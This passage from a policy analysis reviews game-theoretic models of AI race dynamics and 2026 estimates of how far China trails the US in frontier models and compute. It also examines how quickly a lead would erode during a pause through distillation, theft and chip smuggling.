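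In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader has a small lead that puts it exactly on the threshold. Racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's current profit. If the leader slows down and lets the follower draw level, and the follower then races on, the leader gets 0.3396. If the follower instead paces alongside it, the same formulas give about 0.370. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile therefore depends on what the follower does once the lead is gone. In terms of the five conditions, the leader's choice to use up its lead depends on having a safe way to continue afterwards.

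*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a simpler game with the same three ranges. Two developers that always play safe earn 59 points each, but one that plays safe against an unsafe rival earns only 5.4. If both must fix their conduct in advance, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of disaster is below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both kinds of play are equilibria, and above 92.1% only safe play is. These thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen for the game, but they illustrate how a large prize can encourage unsafe play even when the risk of disaster is very high.

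Fudenberg and Koh find that patience and faster progress in safety both favour pacing. When safety progresses quickly, a firm gives up little by keeping to the safety threshold, because the threshold moves nearly as fast as the firm could. A leader therefore has a reason to invest in safety research well before it needs to slow down.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies usually have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their race model as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system.

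A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it gains before the other firm notices and starts racing too. The longer the lag, the bigger that lead and the greater the temptation to cheat. When the hazard is low, pacing can't last however short the lag is, but at a high hazard the firms can sustain it with any lag. In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the lag is below a maximum. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula puts that maximum at about 0.6 time units. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum is under 0.09. A modest fall in perceived danger can therefore make pacing unsustainable even if the lag stays the same.

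One suggestion is that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. A lead also offers some protection, because a follower that cheats must first catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this effect in a model of how long an agreement stays verifiable.

This is consistent with the finding that ignorance is safer, because information arrives at different times in the two models. Armstrong's teams learn their positions and then make one irrevocable choice, so finding out that the race is close can only lead them to take less care. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond, so each knows that the others will retaliate if it cheats.

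Openness is not always enough, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that cannot restart once they stop. They cite Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. In their model, two firms with that preference stop if each sees the other's decision immediately. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

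In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while at moderate levels of trust the firms may stop immediately or never. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Stopping first leaves a leader exposed, and better monitoring alone does not make it attractive until detection is very quick.

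### Followers that gamble and leaders that cannot wait

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can ignore a follower that is far behind, because only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper about rival states, drops that assumption. In its model, either state can cause a disaster that harms both. Each state gradually learns how a technology works, and in every period it can wait, deploy a version it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build.

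A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds off on deploying unless it catches up. A highly hostile follower that is not so far behind will deploy early, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner who is close enough to win by cheating but not by running. The danger falls if the follower catches up, since it no longer needs to gamble. The threat of early deployment may also lead the leader to take more risk, because it can prevent that deployment by winning first.

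So a longer lead is not always safer. A lead is worrying when it leaves the follower capable but frustrated, and a lead of several months over a determined rival could easily do that.

The second result is that safety research can raise the overall chance of disaster by making recklessness more attractive. In one example with low enmity, the leader is one step ahead, and the most powerful version of the technology carries some risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If that risk is below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. If it is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both wait and, if they draw level, deploy only a safer version. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make disaster more likely overall. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements do reduce the total danger, and that point comes sooner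 when enmity is high.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two states that are both ready to deploy AGI. Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the system has a 50% chance of being aligned, and that a misaligned one costs each state 100. The winner takes everything. If the system is worth 60, a state that deploys expects

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30.

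But if its rival deploys first, it expects −50, because it suffers the same catastrophe with no chance of the prize. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss.

The expected loss from a catastrophe (−50) is the same for leading and following, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better than following whenever the system is worth more than 20, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the system is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper limit rises to 220, so the region widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

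The weak point in Tan's comparison is the assumption that a state that waits lets its rival deploy at once and at the same level of risk. If both could wait, each would get zero, which is much better than −30. Tan acknowledges that restraint is stable in a related model by RAND researchers when misalignment is harmful enough, and attributes the difference to the fact that competitors in that model choose before the race begins, while Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given. A genuine lead also changes the comparison. If the follower needs eight more months before it can deploy anything, the leader can spend most of that time improving the odds of alignment, and the cancellation applies only as the follower gets close.

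Another of Tan's results is harder for supporters of a lead to answer. If a state believes that its own system has a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50%, deploying first has an extra benefit, the "saviour premium", equal to the difference in safety times the cost of the catastrophe (0.1 × 100 = 10). That cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy a system of almost no value than let its rival go first. One of the main reasons for wanting a lead is the belief that the follower will take less care. In this model, that belief also gives the leader a reason not to use its lead to delay deployment.

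### What a month of delay costs the leader

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competing companies within one country lose by delaying. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their compute among research, safety and customers, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

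A company will accept another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan calls the required amount a hurdle and derives it as

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. The formula multiplies by N because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all three companies, a reduction in danger of only 0.25% would justify a month of delay, because all the danger would be counted and no company would lose ground to another.

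Under such a rule, the companies would take 69 months to get through the period, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance. The racing figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest to reproduce that pace, so the 18 months are an input to the model. The comparison still shows that most of the haste in the model comes from the prize. If the prize did not depend on speed, the companies would take 55 months, even though each still ignored the danger it imposed on the others.

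Under the same contest formula, a company one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If it uses six months of that lead on safety, its chance falls to about 44%. The loss is moderate, but the company bears it alone while its rivals share the benefit. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

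The number of companies matters a great deal:

| Companies | Hurdle per month of delay | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Companies in this model also offset some of the benefit of safety measures, as the states do in Stafford's. If a rule makes every company put 25% of its compute into safety rather than 5%, the companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. In September 2026, AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Based on this model, Gan expects the accord to do little to slow development, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

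If every company published its research findings at once, none could get ahead of its domestic rivals. They would have no reason to race one another, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But foreign rivals, which Gan's model does not include, could also read the findings.

### The assumptions behind the results

The conclusions about mutual restraint come mostly from models with two competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same resources over more firms shifts the whole industry towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. A model that treats the United States and China as two players assumes that the US government can make several American companies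 act as one. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians also compete with each other, and that a four-year presidential term may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

The leader also has to know the gap, D, to choose a safety level of D/e. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases, in line with Armstrong and colleagues' finding. That may be right for a state deciding whether to race, but it does not help a leader decide how long to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also need to observe the safety threshold, but developers have no agreed way to measure how capable a system they could build safely.

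The models also share the assumption that a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state can expect to survive if it does not attack, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. If a failed AI did most of its damage to the country that deployed it, a trailing state would have less reason to gamble. The models of Armstrong and Stafford also exclude any competitor that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but do not model it. A government with that preference would take more risks than any of the figures above suggest.

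Finally, the leader has to care about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms value safety only because a disaster would end their profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to society would hold back more readily. In practice, the leader's decision depends on its own estimate of the danger, which could be too high or too low. In Roussel and colleagues' example, when the gap is 0.2 and the follower races, a leader that rates the harm from losing control at 1 will race, while one that rates it at 2 will pause.

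## How large is the US lead, and how well can it be measured?

Most 2026 estimates based on broad sets of tests put the best released Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The leading American company has usually been less than two months ahead of its closest American rival. Both figures are uncertain, and a different test or counting rule can change the estimated US lead over China by several months, which is about as long as the pauses that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner have in mind.

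### From scores to months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the gap between the US and China on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

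On 17 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The first American model to score more than a point above that was OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025 and scores 146.8. The gap was therefore eight months.

Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops at once. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until May 2024.

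A later Epoch AI analysis compares open-weight with closed models from January to late May 2026. This is close to a comparison of China and the US, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American frontier models were closed. Open models trailed by an average of four months. However, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead was larger than the uncertainty in the scores could explain, which favored the open models. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the gap would have been six months.

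The difference in points suggests an even longer gap. Open models were eight points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. The fall in the average gap from seven months to four is therefore weak evidence that China has been catching up. Epoch AI's earlier figure for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by that comparison the gap has grown slightly.

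All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. A leader considering a pause needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is less certain because it is a forecast. For older models that Chinese ones have already matched, however, this gap can be measured. In Epoch AI's scores, the Chinese company Moonshot AI passed OpenAI's o3 with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, after 9.4 months, and GPT-5 with Kimi K2.6 in April, after 8.4 months.

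These waits are longer than the backward-looking gaps for 2026, partly because capability jumps when a new model comes out. Kimi K2.6 is better than GPT-5 (August 2025) but worse than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). The gap is 8.4 months counting from GPT-5 and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's method counts from the later model, so it tends to give the lower figure.

### Why government tests and leaderboards disagree

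The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had reported results roughly equal to those of American models that were only two months old.

CAISI used a statistical method that comes from the marking of school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model solves the task with probability

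1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subject areas. V4 Pro scored 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

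The gap varies a great deal from test to test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
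| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The last three rows account for most of the eight months. On the first three rows alone, DeepSeek appears to have almost caught up with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions it used are not public either. There is good reason to prefer such tests, because developers can't train their models on the questions. But outsiders can't check the questions, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also points out that the gap is fairly steady in the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, but widening in CAISI's chart.

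CAISI can partly answer the suspicion of bias. It committed to its set of tests in advance instead of choosing them by their results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. British government testers at UK AISI also found a gap of similar size. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had hacking abilities like those of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The British figures therefore support a lead of several months, but not a growing one.

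Public leaderboards show a much smaller gap. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed". The best American model was 2.7% ahead in March, and American and Chinese models had traded the top spot several times since early 2025.

However, a percentage gap in scores does not show how far ahead a model is in time. At the end of February 2026, the best American model on Epoch AI's index was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a score of 156.6. A model 2.7% below that would be 4.2 points behind, or about three and a half months at 14 points a year. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the same 4.2-point gap would shrink to 1.6%, even though the models had not changed.

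Public tests are also easier to prepare for. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. This would lead leaderboards to understate the gap, as would Epoch AI's own index to the extent that it relies on public tests.

### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old, in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot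 AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, titled his report on K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI".

Moonshot's own results were less clear-cut. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests but Fable 5 on only 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tests concerned vision or agentic work (carrying out multi-step tasks), and none covered hacking or serious mathematics. The blogger then worked out K3's lag in several ways:

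| Method | K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI's index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, fitted trends | 6.1 months |
| Epoch AI's index, time for China to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 months (range 8.7–14.4) |

The last row is a forward-looking gap and depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview. K3's score on Epoch AI's index is also an estimate, scaling01's own preliminary calculation of 155.5, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. American models passed the low end of that range about seven months before K3 came out and the high end about three months before. The uncertainty about this one score therefore changes the gap by about four months, which is almost as large as the disagreement between the methods.

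Agentic work and short coding problems, where Chinese models are strongest, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. So Epoch AI's broader index is better for a general comparison. But the plans that rely on a lead mostly concern automated AI research, where coding matters more than it does in a general index. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, and such code makes research experiments faster and cheaper. The lead may therefore be shorter than the general figure in the work that matters most to those plans.

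The US lead was clearly longer in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, with 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. The two institutes did not estimate the lead in months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, with a median guess of six.

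Figures from the autumn differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In October, China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had fallen to about 3%, from 9% in May, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The Bloomberg figure is a percentage, with the weakness already described, and Ahmed's is a warning about what may happen, so neither is a good reason to abandon the range of four to eight months.

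### Models and progress that outsiders cannot see

Epoch AI can score only the models that companies release, and the leading American companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it on 7 April. In June, the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos. Measuring the US lead from Fable 5's release could therefore understate it by three and a half months, although the February version may not have been finished.

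This delay would add in full to the American lead only if Chinese companies released every model as soon as it was ready, which they don't always do. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models proprietary. Outsiders then have to estimate how advanced each country's unreleased models are, and the gap between them could be longer or shorter than the public one.

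The pace of work inside the companies is also hard to see. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their research. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the gains were perhaps noticeable in April but not yet large, and will probably become large within a few years. Companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models as researchers, so the gap in model capabilities could then widen even if the gap in compute did not. Outsiders would find out only when the companies released the resulting models.

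Thezvi commented on the shrinking gap that "the months are denser now." Because progress is faster, a follower six months behind in 2026 may be further behind in ability than one six months behind in 2024.

### The lead in compute

The United States is much further ahead in compute than in models. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures cover only the two companies' new chips, not all the compute available in each country. Google and Amazon also make chips, and Chinese developers also use American chips, some of which they smuggle in or rent abroad. Anthropic also cites a country-level estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

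Epoch AI finds a similar ratio between companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. If a developer's compute tripled every year, a hypothetical rate, it would take 25 months to grow tenfold, yet Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average.

This is partly because developers differ in how well they use their compute. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that the American company xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, but Grok 4 has the lower score. Companies also need compute for experiments and serving customers, so not all of a larger total goes into a better model.

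Followers can also save compute by inventing more efficient methods, copying the leaders' methods, or using distillation. Epoch AI doubts that inventing or copying helps followers much more than leaders, because finding new methods takes many experiments and leaders can copy too. It guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage by "several times" but does not remove it.

Compute may be a better guide to where the gap is going than to how large it is now. Epoch AI thinks the gap in models has stayed roughly steady because the compute gap has, and considers it unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire takes V4 as a sign that the American lead is holding and export controls are working. But in the trends that scaling01 fits to the two indexes, the direction of the gap depends on the index.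 China never catches up on Epoch AI's index, but it passes the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The leading company's margin

The leading company's closest competitor is usually American. Epoch AI's scores and scaling01's score of 160 for Fable 5 give a rough estimate of how long each leading American model stayed ahead of every other American company's models.

| Leading model | Released | First American rival to match it | Days ahead |
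|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
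| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

The median of the seven leads is 47 days, or about seven weeks. Each lead is measured from a model's release until another company's model passed it, so it should be compared with the 8.4 months that Chinese developers took to pass GPT-5, which Google passed in 3.4 months. Only two of the seven leads lasted two months, the low end of the range that Greenblatt assumes for a company acting without the government. In five of the seven cases, a company that stopped work for three months after releasing its model would have lost first place before it started again.

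Many score differences are smaller than the margin of error, so some of these leads may have been ties. A steadier lead could also develop. On scaling01's trend line, Anthropic's score has been rising by 18 points a year, or 25 with Mythos Preview included, while OpenAI's has been rising by 14. If both trends held for another year, Anthropic would gain three to nine months on OpenAI, measured at OpenAI's pace. But each trend is based on only a few releases, and on the Artificial Analysis index the two companies' scores have followed almost the same path.

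Unreleased models make a company's lead harder to judge than the country's, because a company can keep a model secret for a few months, which may be longer than its entire lead over its rivals. If Mythos Preview was as good in February as scaling01 estimates it was in April, Anthropic already had a model that no other American company had publicly matched by the end of May, three months later. But OpenAI may have had its own unreleased model by then, so Anthropic could not have known from public scores whether it was three months ahead or level.

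## How quickly would a lead disappear if the leader slowed down?

If every American developer stopped capabilities work, a lead of four to eight months would probably last about six to 12 months, provided China stole nothing important in the meantime. China could take longer than four to eight months to catch up because its developers copy a good deal from American ones, and they would have less to copy once the Americans stopped. "The leader" here means the United States as a whole, except in the passages about single companies.

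### The catch-up formula

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both countries normally move at the same speed. If the leader drops to a fraction s of its normal speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − s months every month, and the follower catches up after

L / (1 − s) months.

Now suppose that a share d of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's current work. When the leader slows down, that share slows down too, and the follower's speed falls to (1 − d) + ds. Subtracting the leader's speed, s, leaves (1 − d)(1 − s), so catching up takes

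L / ((1 − d)(1 − s)) months.

For a lead of eight months, the formula gives these times:

| Leader's speed | Follower copies nothing | Half of the follower's progress is copying |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half speed | 16 months | 32 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 32 months | 64 months |

Theft shortens the lead, L. If spies take a model that is two months behind the leader's best, an eight-month lead becomes a two-month lead, and the leader can pause fully for only two months before the follower catches up, assuming the follower copies nothing more. Theft during a pause is worse because the stolen model doesn't go out of date, as it normally would when the leader moves on. A follower that steals a paused leader's best model has drawn level.

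The follower can keep copying the leader's existing work during a pause, which the formula doesn't account for. It can query released models, read published papers and figure out how the leader's methods work. If this backlog kept the follower at full speed until it caught up, an eight-month lead would last eight months, however much the follower depended on copying.

*Agreements Have a Clock* has a more realistic version. In its model, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying. Copying continues after the leader stops but brings in less and less as the gap narrows. In the simplest case, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, a full pause can last

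L × ln(1/(1 − d)) / d months,

where ln is the natural logarithm and d is the share of the follower's progress that came from copying just before the pause.

| Share of progress from copying | Simple formula, 8-month lead | With copying that fades |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 11 months |
| 60% | 20 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 40 months | 16 months |

In the same model, a leader that slows without stopping may never lose first place. The follower cannot pass the leader as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, the leader can slow to half speed and stay ahead. The lead still shrinks, from eight months to four in about 11 months, which leaves much less time for a full pause later.

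### Distillation

Distillation is the best documented way of copying. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A developer can keep and reuse such examples, so blocking its access later does not undo the copying.

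In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI). Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls this the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, partly through grey-market intermediaries that hide where requests come from. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 less than six weeks after Fable 5 became public, so a follower can apparently copy from a released model within weeks.

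China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, adds that the advisory provides no evidence. At least one detail in the advisory is also doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year.

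The two governments had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that, in the same month, the ministry claimed many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

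Neither side disputes that Chinese companies distil American models, but they disagree about how much of the gap this closes. The American official said that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have come closer. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI has the most useful, though patchy, evidence on how much distillation helps. Developers have distilled R1 with only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, so the quantities in the advisory are large enough to matter. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the data. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts a tenfold disadvantage in compute by "several times".

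Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If distillation saves a follower a factor of three in compute, it is worth a little under half of that, or about six to 11 months. Without distillation, the present lead of four to eight months might be 10 to 19 months, close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Alexander's estimate and the factor of three are both rough guesses, but they suggest that distillation may be worth as much as the whole present lead.

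Distillation would help a follower less during a pause. It can bring the follower's model close to the model it copies, but not past it. The follower also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to make its model reason well in many settings. A leader could prevent followers from distilling its strongest model by keeping it inside the company, though it would give up the revenue from selling it.

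### Theft and published research

Much less is known about theft. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, assumes that Chinese intelligence services have "deeply penetrated" all the American AI companies, but admits that there is little transparency about this. If he is right, the follower may already have some of the leader's unreleased methods, and the lead that outsiders measure from released models already reflects any benefit the follower has gained from them. Theft of the newest weights would be a separate and much larger loss.

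A follower that steals the leader's weights still needs chips to run the model and people who can improve it. That is why DeepCent, the Chinese company in *AI 2027*, remains two months behind after stealing the weights. But a company that has paused cannot rely on staying ahead in research, so it has to guard its weights better than one that has not paused.

A follower can learn a lot without stealing anything. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and a new product may reveal a successful idea even if the company publishes no details. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

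Copying an idea still takes time. Epoch AI assumes that a training run takes three months, during which a leader that has not paused moves further ahead. If the leader pauses, it loses that advantage, and the follower can use those months to apply everything the leader has already made public.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chips affect the follower's own research, which is the part of its progress that would continue during a pause. The follower can get American chips by smuggling them, renting them in foreign data centres or buying them under licence.

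Smuggling is substantial. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, as Anthropic notes. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026:

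| Chinese access to American chips | New American compute as a multiple of new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 |
| The United States also allows sales of advanced chips | about 2 |

At Alexander's rate of one to two years per factor of ten, a fall from 10 to 2 would eventually shorten the US lead by about eight to 17 months. The figures cover only one year's new chips, though, so the effect on each country's total would build up over several years.

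The rules on licensed sales changed several times in 2026. The most advanced chips remain banned, but in January the United States began considering, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, a powerful older Nvidia chip. Beijing also required import licences, and the first chips arrived only in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each buyer's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the same family to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

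Renting was for a long time the easiest way round the ban, because the law covered the sale of chips and not remote access to them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

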